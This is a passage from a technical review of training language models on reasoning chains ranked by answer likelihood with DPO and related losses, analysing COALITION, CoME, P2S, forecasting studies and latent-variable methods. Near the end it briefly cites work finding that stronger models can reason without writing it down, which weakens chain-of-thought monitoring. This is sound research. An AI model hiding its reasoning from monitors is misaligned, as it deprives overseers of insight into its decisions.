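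Pairs from a single model can work. Lanchantin and colleagues improved a model's maths accuracy with answer-checked pairs of its own chains, but they had more chains to choose from. If the single-model version of COALITION sampled only two chains per question, many pairs may have contained nearly equivalent reasoning, and small differences in wording could have decided which chain won.

Patnaik and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of diversity. To show that their variants differ, they measured how much the two chains differ in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values from 0.68 to 0.81. They do not report this score for two samples from one model, so the measurement does not show that the variants produce more varied chains than ordinary sampling does.

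In *Learning Together to Perform Better*, Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), from the same group, again used several instances of one model. Their method, COLLATE, also ranks chains by answer likelihood and trains with DPO. They tested it on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it outperformed several baselines in the same three areas: maths, language inference and common sense. This result supports combining the ranking rule with varied sources of chains, but it does not explain the single-model failure.

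COALITION also lacks a baseline that uses answer-checked pairs. The gap is serious because four of its five datasets are multiple-choice. A chain for such a question usually names an option, so an answer check might have selected many of the same pairs.

### Agreement with human and GPT-4o choices

Patnaik and colleagues also tested whether people would choose the same chains. They took 15 test questions from each dataset, 75 in total, and showed two paid annotators the chains that the two variants generated, in mixed order. The annotators preferred one chain over the other in 62.67% of cases (about 47 questions). In 80.85% of those, the preferred chain also had the higher answer likelihood.

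That corresponds to 38 matches out of 47, compared with about 23 expected from random choices. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 90%. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each variant's chain was better about equally often, a kappa of 0.51 means the annotators made the same choice about three quarters of the time. The likelihood score may therefore match an annotator about as well as another annotator would.

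GPT-4o made the same comparisons on the full test sets, and its choices matched the likelihood ranking in 88% of cases. Agreement was highest on GSM8K, at 92.7%, and lowest on WinoGrande, at 85.1%. Sampling error is small because these figures cover thousands of comparisons. However, GPT-4o was not a close substitute for the annotators, because it judged that revision had improved the chain in about 60% of cases, whereas they saw an improvement in 36%.

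Neither study shows whether the agreement reflects the quality of the explanation or only the correctness of the answer. The instructions defined a useful chain as one that correctly explains how to derive the answer. If only one of two chains reaches the right answer, ranking them by human judgment, GPT-4o, likelihood or a plain answer check will tend to give the same result. A better test would use only pairs in which both chains are right or both are wrong, but Patnaik and colleagues do not report agreement for such pairs.

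### Combining the answer check with information gain

*CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison with answer-checked pairs that COALITION lacks. The researchers train an agent to operate phone apps. At each step, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, then writes a summary of the screen, a plan for the next subtask and a decision about what to do. It then outputs an exact action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The dataset supplies the correct action, which is the reference answer.

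Their score, called information gain, measures how much each stage of the reasoning changes the log-likelihood of that action. If $z_1$ to $z_3$ are the summary, the plan and the decision, the gain of stage $e$ is

$$G_e = \log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_e) - \log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{e-1})$$

Adding the three gains cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the whole chain's gain over the no-chain baseline. Separately trained scorers supply the probabilities for each stage.

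Liu and colleagues add a check that each stage raises the likelihood of the correct action. Suppose that likelihood is 0.20 without a chain, 0.30 after the summary, 0.15 after the plan and 0.60 after the decision. The gains in log-likelihood are 0.41, −0.69 and 1.39, for a total of 1.10. COALITION's filter would accept this chain because the correct action is three times as likely with it as without it. Liu and colleagues' check would flag it because the plan halved the likelihood.

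They sample ten chains per step and build the pair based on how many end in the correct action. Accuracy here is a score between 0 and 1 that gives partial credit, for example to clicks near the target.

| Result of the ten chains | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Highest product of total gain and accuracy, among chains in which every stage helps | Lowest total gain, among chains with a stage that does not help |
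| Some correct | Correct chain with the highest product, preferably one in which every stage helps | Wrong chain with the lowest total gain |
| All wrong | The labelled chain from the dataset | Lowest total gain |

Multiplying gain by accuracy can rank a less accurate chain above a more accurate one when no correct chain has a positive total gain. For example, a chain with a gain of −0.5 and an accuracy of 0.9 scores −0.45, while a chain with the same gain and an accuracy of 0.2 scores higher, at −0.10.

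#### Comparison with answer-checked pairs

On AITZ, a set of phone tasks, the agent chose the correct action 62.25% of the time before preference training. Pairs based only on the correctness of the action raised this to 65.37%, and pairs that also used information gain raised it to 66.98%. On AMEX, another set of phone tasks, the figures were 67.28%, 70.20% and 72.61%. Correctness alone produced 66% of the total improvement on AITZ and 55% on AMEX.

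On AITZ, using information gain improved clicks by 3.0 points over the answer-checked version but lowered typing by 2.4 points and button presses by 2.3. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as better in every action category. They argue that clicks improved because a small error in the intermediate reasoning, such as a mistake in describing a button, can send the click to the wrong place.

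They also tested which groups of chains to use. Training only on groups with both right and wrong chains gave an accuracy of 65.93% on AITZ and 72.15% on AMEX. Adding the groups in which all ten chains were correct, which an answer check cannot use, raised accuracy to 66.98% and 72.61%. The gains of 1.1 and 0.5 points are fairly direct evidence that ranking correct chains against one another can help, but they are small and come without error bars.

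Adding the groups in which every chain was wrong lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on AITZ and 2.6 points on AMEX. In the pairs built from these groups, the chosen response is the labelled chain, which the agent did not write. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in style between that chain and the agent's own output. They did not test choosing the least bad wrong chain, as a pure likelihood ranking would, so their result does not settle whether pairs built that way would help.

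In the best AITZ training set, much of the difference in gain between chosen and rejected chains appears at the decision stage, just before the action, where the score comes close to an answer check. The average gain at that stage was 0.07 for chosen chains and −0.43 for rejected ones, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the screen summary.

Using a 72-billion-parameter scorer instead of a 7-billion-parameter one did not improve accuracy on AITZ, which was 66.85% with the larger model and 66.98% with the smaller. According to Liu and colleagues, the larger model fitted the correct actions so well that the differences between stages shrank.

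### Selecting a single reference chain

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer likelihood to select one good chain instead of a pair. The model receives the question and the reference answer and writes several chains that lead to that answer. The program discards badly formatted chains and keeps the one that gives the reference answer the highest log-likelihood.

The selected chain then guides online reinforcement learning. When the model writes a new chain without seeing the answer, the program splits it into steps and measures, after each one, how much the text so far raises the probability of the rest of the selected chain. The model receives credit for steps that lead towards the selected chain, even if the new chain's final answer is wrong. In the full system, this credit applies only when none of the sampled chains reaches a correct answer.

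An experiment on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, measured the effect of selecting chains by score. Accuracy, averaged over three model graders, was 70.70% with the highest-scoring chain as the guide, 68.40% with no guide, and 66.21% with a randomly chosen chain, so a random chain was worse than none. This agrees with COALITION's filter results, in which training on poorly selected chains also hurt performance.

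The random version skipped the entire selection procedure, possibly including the format check, so the likelihood may not account for the full 4.5 points. Zhong and colleagues ran the experiment on one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Letting the model see the answer while it writes chains also makes answer leakage more likely, because a chain that simply states the answer can receive a very high score.

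### Forecasts ranked by the real outcome

For questions about the future, the reference answer does not exist when the model writes its chain. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) waited for the outcomes and used them to rank the chains. They collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each training question, a model read a summary of recent news, then wrote a chain that ended in a probability. They ran the model again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability, which produced 9,427 pairs.

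The chosen chain is the one whose forecast $p$ is closer to the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two chains forecast 4% and 8% and the event does not happen, the 4% chain is chosen. A smaller distance $|p - o|$ means a higher answer likelihood, because $1 - |p - o|$ is the probability that the chain gave to the outcome that occurred. The model writes this probability as part of its answer, whereas the usual score is computed from its token probabilities.

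Turtel and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models with DPO, again with $\beta$ at 0.1, and tested them on 2,300 later questions. They also trained control models on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels, a check that COALITION and CoME lack. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Model | Before training | Random labels | Ranked by outcome |
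|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The models trained on correctly ranked pairs did better than both the originals and the controls, and the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Phi-4 got about a third of its improvement when trained with random labels. Turtel and colleagues suggest that it learned facts from the news summaries, since its original training data ended earlier. The rest of Phi-4's improvement and all of DeepSeek-R1's came from the ranking.

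Ranking chains by the likelihood of the known answer can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two chains forecast 70% and 95%. The 95% chain ranks higher whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, even though its forecast is worse. When the event doesn't happen, the 95% forecast has a much larger error, but DPO uses only the order of the two chains. Ranking by squared error would not help, because it produces the same order for any single question.

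The results are consistent with some movement in this direction. The share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts that were very accurate (Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, and the share that were very inaccurate (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 showed the same pattern. Bolder forecasts would produce both changes, and on these test questions the gains outweighed the losses.

Later work on forecasting also used the size of the error. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) replaces the pairs with online reinforcement learning and uses the negative Brier score as the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes substantial accuracy gains from this approach for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 110,000 resolved events. With this reward, the 70% forecast in the example does better on average than the 95% one, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 instead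 of 0.27.

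## What training on these pairs teaches the model

How much a model loses by learning only which of two chains ranks higher depends on what it would learn from the answer likelihoods themselves.

### The chain as a hidden variable

The training data contain a question and its reference answer but not the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity of this kind a hidden, or latent, variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat reasoning chains this way. The model's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the answer likelihood averaged over every chain it might write, weighted by how often it writes each one:

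$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model viewed as a set of probabilities for different chains.

Suppose that training rewards each chain with its log answer likelihood and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's chains. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the scorer stays fixed, the quantity to maximise is

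$$J(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\left[\log p(a \mid x, z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}$$

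where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so $J$ is largest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. This is the general formula behind DPO, with the log answer likelihood as the reward.

At $\beta = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the probability that the model wrote each chain given that it went on to produce the reference answer. Take a question for which the model writes only three chains:

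| Chain | Reference model | Answer likelihood | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.777 | 0.992 |
| Chance of the reference answer | 0.30 | | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Multiplying each prior by its answer likelihood gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, which sum to 0.30. Dividing by that sum gives posteriors of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Chain B has the highest posterior, even though the answer is more likely after chain C, because the reference model generates B three times as often as C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, which nearly eliminates A and B.

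Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same connection for rewards in general. They also point out that maximising the reward without the penalty makes the policy collapse. In the example, it would write only chain C. The exponent therefore determines how much variety the policy keeps, and with a small $\beta$ the result depends heavily on the scorer being right about which chain is best.

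### Training towards the target directly

Several methods train towards this kind of target without preference pairs. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps one chain in memory for each question. At each step, the model proposes a new chain $z'$, which replaces the stored chain $z$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(a \mid x, z')}{p(a \mid x, z)}\right\}$$

If chain C is in memory and the model proposes chain B, B replaces C with probability 0.5/0.9, or 56%. A ranking would always keep C. Because the rule sometimes accepts the lower-scoring chain, the stored chains come to follow the posterior. Training the model to reproduce them raises its overall chance of giving the reference answer.

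In their main version, Phan and colleagues simplified the likelihood to 1 if a chain ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, so the acceptance rule became an answer check. On GSM8K, this worked better than training on solutions written by people. The target is then the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) still treats that distribution as the ideal source of training examples, since a correct solution from elsewhere may be too unlike the model's own writing to learn from easily.

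Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, use the log answer likelihood itself. Their method, LaTRO, samples 16 chains per question and maximises $J$ with online reinforcement learning. Across three models with up to 8 billion parameters, it raised GSM8K accuracy by an average of 12.5 points over the starting models and 9.6 points over fine-tuning on the written solutions. On ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, the gain over the starting models was only 1 point. These figures are probably a little too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its test accuracy.

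LaTRO sets $\beta$ to 0.05 for GSM8K and 0.25 for ARC-Challenge. The corresponding exponents are 20 and 4, so both targets are considerably sharper than the posterior. LaTRO also trains the model to give the reference answer after each sampled chain, which ranking with a frozen scorer does not do. Some of its gain may therefore come from using the chains better rather than from producing better chains.

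#### Jensen's inequality and the bound in JEPO

The average log answer likelihood is not quite the same objective as the overall chance of the reference answer. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \log p(a \mid x, z) \;\le\; \log \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

For the reference model in the example, the left side of the bound is −1.60 and the right side is log 0.30, or −1.20. The gap between the two sides, here 0.40, equals the KL divergence between the current policy and the posterior. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, JEPO, on this bound.

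However, a small gap is not evidence of good reasoning. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same bound during pretraining, shows that the two sides of the bound are equal only when the answer has the same probability after every chain the model might write, which would be true of a model that ignored its chains.

The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose half of one policy's chains have an answer likelihood of 0.9 and the other half have 0.001. This policy gives the reference answer about 45% of the time, and its average log-likelihood is −3.51. A policy whose chains all have a likelihood of 0.3 gives the reference answer only 30% of the time, but its average log-likelihood is higher, at −1.20. Training on the average logarithm would therefore favour the second policy, because the logarithm of a near-zero likelihood is a large negative number that pulls down the first policy's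 average.

Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the likelihoods of several chains before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

With two chains at a time, the bound in the three-chain example rises from −1.60 to −1.43, and it approaches −1.20 as the number of chains $n$ grows. JEPO was tested on maths problems with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four chains per update. The version that averages the likelihoods before taking the log learned faster than the plain one. On held-out problems, it did about as well as online reinforcement learning with an answer check that recognises equivalent expressions, although JEPO never used that check in training. Later experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues weaken the case for the tighter bound, since the plain log-likelihood worked well in all their settings.

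The choice between the two bounds makes no difference to preference pairs. In JEPO, a chain's credit is the logarithm of the known answer's average likelihood across the group, minus the same quantity computed without that chain. This credit rises with the likelihood of the answer given that chain, so ranking chains by credit gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

### What a preference label leaves out

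DPO could reach the target $\pi^*$, but only with a different kind of label. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that preferences come from people whose choices vary, with the Bradley–Terry model giving the probability of each choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) writes this model in terms of strengths, which are the exponentials of the rewards. If the reward is the log answer likelihood, the strength is simply the answer likelihood, and

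$$P(z \text{ beats } z') = \frac{p(a \mid x, z)}{p(a \mid x, z) + p(a \mid x, z')}$$

Chain C should therefore beat chain B in 0.9/1.4, or 64%, of comparisons. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the DPO gradient is zero at the target policy when labels follow this model. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the target policy triples C's probability and raises B's by two thirds, so the difference in their log-probability gains is log 1.8, or 0.59. Since $\sigma(0.59) = 0.64$, which matches the share of labels favouring C, the gradients from labels favouring C and those favouring B cancel.

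A ranking always labels C the winner over B, so training keeps pushing the two chains apart after they have reached the target. The loss for the pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. How far apart the chains end up therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and $\beta$ rather than on their scores. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related criticism, that DPO's best policy can be undefined when the data contain too few constraints, and that the penalty for drifting then also stops working as intended.

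The Bradley–Terry model gives the better chain a 50.25% chance of winning when the gap in log answer likelihood is 0.01, and a 99.3% chance when the gap is 5. Ranking treats the better chain as the certain winner in both cases. COALITION's filter would not necessarily remove pairs with the smaller gap, because it compares the chosen chain with the no-chain baseline, not the rejected chain. If the baseline is 0.50, a pair of chains with answer likelihoods of 0.600 and 0.594 would pass, even though a trivial difference in notation could have decided their order.

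In practice, most chains appear in only one pair, so the model has to learn from features that many chains share. If chains with units written out win 64% of comparisons with chains without them, the labels for that feature are mixed, and the model should learn only a moderate preference for it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the mix of labels depends on how often a feature wins, not by how much. The model could learn a stronger preference for a feature that nearly always adds 0.01 to the score than for one that usually adds 5 but sometimes fails.

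Failing to match the exact posterior may do no harm. In the example, the posterior gives the reference answer only 54% of the time, while the target at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 90% of the time. If the scores are reliable, a policy that strongly favours the best chain will be more accurate. The more serious problem is that ranking teaches the model to favour one chain this strongly even where the scores barely differ.

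### Using the size of the gap

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs whose gap is below a minimum. This removes the near-ties, but it leaves fewer pairs to train on and still treats them all alike. Other methods make the loss depend on the gap.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a margin term, the offset $\Delta$, to give the loss $-\log \sigma(h - \Delta)$, where $h$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' gains over the reference model. The offset grows with the difference between the responses' scores. For ranked chains, the score gap could serve as the offset. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) covers a fixed margin with the same formula, but a fixed margin would not help here because it is the same for every pair.

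Soft labels replace the certain label with a probability $\hat p$ between 0.5 and 1, such as the Bradley–Terry probability above. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways of using them. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the given order with the loss for the reverse order, in proportions $\hat p$ and $1 - \hat p$. The paper's own method, geometric DPO, multiplies $h$ by $2\hat p - 1$, which is close to zero when the two chains are nearly tied.

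The weights below show how strongly each loss pushes two chains apart at the start of training, assuming the offset equals the score gap and the soft label is the Bradley–Terry probability.

| Loss | Weight for a gap of 0.01 | Weight for a gap of 5 | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never, but it fades |
| DPO with a minimum gap of 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Never, but it fades |
| DPO with an offset | 0.50 | 0.99 | Never, but it fades once $h$ passes the gap |
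| Conservative DPO | 0.0025 | 0.49 | When $h$ equals the gap |
| Geometric DPO | 0.0025 | 0.49 | Never, but it fades |

The offset makes wide gaps count about twice as much but leaves near-ties at full strength, so it does little to reduce the effect of unreliable labels. Both soft-label methods give the near-tie about 1/200 as much influence as the other pair. Of these losses, only conservative DPO leads to the target $\pi^*$, at least if the pairs cover all the relevant chains and the model is flexible enough to fit them.

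Reaching the target was a disadvantage in the paper's experiments. In an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most probable action stayed in a region of low reward where the training data were dense. With DPO and geometric DPO, the most probable action moved to the region of high reward. The posterior in the three-chain example has the same weakness, because a model that always picks its most probable chain would write B instead of C. Geometric DPO also did better than conservative DPO in tests on summarisation, chat and planning, particularly when most labels had only moderate confidence.

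Evidence for the offset also comes from other tasks. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and looked for the models with the highest reward for a given amount of drift. All of these models came from DPO with an offset when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a test on avoiding toxic text, the share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000, so the advantage there was clearest with less data. A classifier supplied the sentiment scores, so the size of each gap in score was meaningful by design. The gap in answer likelihood is less certain to measure how much better one chain's reasoning is.

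Another approach stops the margin from growing indefinitely. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues object to the assumption that a reward for each response can replace preferences between pairs. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains the difference in gains towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses this loss for translation because its labels are deterministic, as they are in a ranking. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5 for every pair, so IPO limits the margin but still ignores the score gap. A version with soft labels multiplies the target by $2\hat p - 1$, which gives 0.025 for a gap of 0.01 and 4.9 for a gap of 5.

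#### Pairing the best chain with the worst

When a model samples many chains per question, the program can widen the score gap within each pair by matching the highest-scoring chain with the lowest. In the example, C should beat A 90% of the time, so treating C as the certain winner distorts the preference less than it does when C is paired with B. More samples also make a rare good chain more likely to appear. Chain C appears for 19% of such questions with two samples and 65% with ten.

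Pairing the highest-scoring chain with the lowest is risky because extreme scores are more likely to be errors. If one chain in ten gets a high score by hinting at the answer, choosing the best of ten will often select it. The two chains may also be too easy to tell apart, since a model learns little about careful reasoning when a sound chain is preferred to a garbled one. CoME pairs extremes when all its sampled chains are correct, and Lanchantin and colleagues pair them for chat requests, but the gains they report do not isolate the effect of this choice.

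Rafailov and colleagues also extend DPO to complete rankings of several responses. This would keep the middle chains but still use only the chains' order.

### When the chosen chain becomes less likely

DPO raises the probability of the chosen chain relative to the rejected one, which does not guarantee that the chosen chain becomes more likely. A margin of 5 can mean that the chosen chain gained 2 in log-probability while the rejected chain fell by 3, or that the chosen chain fell by 1 while the rejected chain fell by 6. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may never have been scored.

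Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that this makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning, where a response should be correct and not merely better than another. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 pairs of maths solutions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made each chosen solution by correcting the errors in a rejected one with as few changes as possible. Late in DPO training, the probability of the chosen solutions stopped rising, while that of the rejected ones fell rapidly. They also cite earlier work that found cases in which the chosen response became less likely.

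When chains are ranked by answer likelihood, a fall in the chosen chain's probability is sometimes correct. At $\beta = 1$, the target multiplies each chain's probability by its answer likelihood divided by the average answer likelihood, which is 0.30 in the example. If the program pairs a chain whose answer likelihood is 0.20 with one at 0.10, the chosen chain should lose a third of its probability because its answer likelihood is below average. A fall is harmful when the chosen chain is above average, as chain C is.

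A common reply is to add a term that rewards the chosen response's probability directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. Pang and colleagues trained their maths models with a loss of this type, and *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* combines the same term with IPO. The term also fits the hidden-variable view, since TRICE trains the model to reproduce chains drawn from the posterior. But chains that win a ranking follow a somewhat different distribution from the posterior. Imitating the better of two samples would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19, while the posterior gives them 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. With the best of ten, C's probability would be 0.65. The number of samples determines how sharp this distribution is, and the size of the score gaps again has no effect.

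When Lin and Han trained only on the chosen solutions, the rejected ones became more likely too. The two solutions in each pair begin with the same text, so making that text more likely raises the probability of both. The shared beginning cancels out in the DPO term, which acts only where the solutions diverge. The combined loss therefore still needs the rejected solution, and a large $\lambda$ could undo some of the separation between the two.

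Ordinary training on the chosen solutions also steadily reduced the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, whereas DPO did not. Lin and Han found that the score stayed stable if they replaced the plain log-probability with $-\log \sigma(\beta\, g(y_c))$, where $g$ is the gain over the reference model. Training with this loss stops raising a response's probability once the response has become much more likely than it was at the start, while training with the plain log-probability keeps raising it.

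Their preferred loss adds a matching term for the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\, g(y_c)) - \log \sigma(-\beta\, g(y_r))$$

Unlike DPO, this loss penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability even when the rejected response's probability falls further. Training with the corrected solutions and a variant of the loss that shifts both terms by a running average raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 6.2% across maths and other tasks.

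The method suits pairs of right and wrong solutions better than pairs from a ranking. If two chains give the reference answer likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.90, both are reliable, but the separate terms would train the model to avoid the second chain outright. Training toward the posterior would make both chains more likely whenever the model's average likelihood is below 0.90.

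## When a higher score means better reasoning

All of these losses take it for granted that the chain with the higher answer likelihood contains the better reasoning. What counts as better is itself open to argument. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, collected twelve attributes that earlier studies had used to judge written reasoning, including correct steps, completeness, accurate arithmetic and conciseness. The answer likelihood measures none of these directly. It measures how a chain affects one model's prediction of one answer, and five premises connect that effect with the quality of the reasoning:

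1. The reference answer is correct.
2. The scorer's prediction depends on the chain, and not only on the answer it already favoured.
3. The chain makes the answer more likely by supporting it, not merely by stating it.
4. Differences between the scorer's probabilities reflect differences in reasoning.
5. A chain that leads to the correct answer gets there by correct steps.

A premise that fails can add either noise or systematic error to the labels. If the error is noise, the wrong chain wins occasionally, with no consistent pattern. Sound reasoning still wins most comparisons, so a larger set of pairs compensates for the mistakes. Systematic error favors wrong chains that share a feature, such as stating the answer early, and training on more pairs reinforces that feature in the model.

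### Errors in the reference answer

If the answer key for the letter problem gives 312 instead of 624, the faulty chain scores higher than the sound one. If the model assigns 312 a probability of 0.95 after the faulty chain and 0.01 after the sound one, the score gap is 4.6. Requiring a minimum gap would not remove this pair, and with soft labels it would count as one of the most reliable. COALITION's filter would also keep it, because 312 is more likely after the faulty chain than without a chain.

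A typing error in the answer key, such as 642, matters less because neither chain makes that number likely. Their order is then close to random, and the pair adds noise. The error is systematic when the key contains mistakes that models also tend to make, which can easily happen if another model wrote it.

Some questions have no single correct answer. For each of 1,599 sentence pairs in the dataset ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to match the distribution of these judgments instead of a single label.

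A ranking could also use the spread of people's labels. Suppose 60 people chose "follows" and 40 chose "neither". The scorer gives these labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 after a one-sided chain, and 0.60 and 0.40 after a balanced one. If the majority label is the reference answer, the one-sided chain ranks higher. If each label's log-likelihood is instead weighted by the share of people who chose it, the balanced chain ranks higher, with a score of −0.67 against −1.23.

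Few datasets have that many labels. A safeguard that needs fewer labels is to set aside questions where most sampled chains agree on an answer other than the reference. Someone then has to check these questions, because they will include hard questions with correct reference answers as well as mislabelled ones.

### Whether the scorer uses the chain

A scorer may strongly favour one answer before the prompt contains any reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) calls this preference the model's belief and measures it by the probabilities the model gives the options in a multiple-choice question without a reasoning chain. A belief is strong when one option has most of the probability and weak when several options share it.

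One experiment tested whether a chain can overcome a model's belief by having one model answer questions using chains that another model had written. It included only chains that contained enough information to settle the question and pointed to a different option from the one the answering model favoured. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B took turns in each role, on two sets of questions about everyday and social common sense. The answering model switched to the chain's option in 57% to 83% of cases when its belief was weak and 38% to 51% when it was strong, depending on the models and the questions.

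In some of those cases the model was probably right not to follow the chain, since Wan and colleagues counted agreement with the chain whether or not the chain was correct. The likelihood of the reference answer can also rise a good deal without that answer becoming the top option. But if a scorer often ignores the chain when it is confident, its scores on those questions are weak evidence of how good the reasoning is.

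How much a chain matters also varies between tasks. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains off after each sentence and had a 175-billion-parameter model answer from what remained. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without a chain, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the chains instead of cutting them, the tasks ranked in almost the same order by how much the answer depended on the chain. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains.

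A chain can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, came second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the chain, but chains raised accuracy on it by only 1 point. Wan and colleagues found that chains lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 69.0% on CommonsenseQA, which is also one of COALITION's test sets.

#### What a strong belief does to a ranking

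A strong belief does not reorder chains by itself, but it can shrink the gap between them. Suppose a sound chain triples the odds of the reference answer and a faulty chain cuts them to a third:

| No-chain baseline | After the sound chain | After the faulty chain | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 2.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

The sound chain always ranks higher, but with a baseline of 0.95 the gap is so small that a difference in notation could reverse it. Rankings are therefore noisier when the scorer already gives the correct answer a high probability. Losses that use the size of the gap would give such pairs little weight and give the most weight to questions that the scorer gets wrong on its own. In practice, the gap for those questions may be smaller than in the table, because a chain changes the scorer's probabilities less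 when they already strongly favor one answer.

The error becomes systematic if one part of a chain affects the score more than the rest. Wan and colleagues observed that a step that states a conclusion outright strongly influences the final prediction. Ranking chains by such a score would favour firm conclusions over the steps that lead to them.

Newer models can also reason more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes improve it further. A forum post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), compiles evidence on the same question and also reports a strong correlation between this ability and how well the base model predicts text.

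A scorer with this ability can fill in missing steps. If a chain for the letter problem stops at "6 pages each time, twice a week", it may still give 624 nearly as high a probability as it does after a complete chain. The ranking then no longer favours complete reasoning.

#### Making the score depend on the chain

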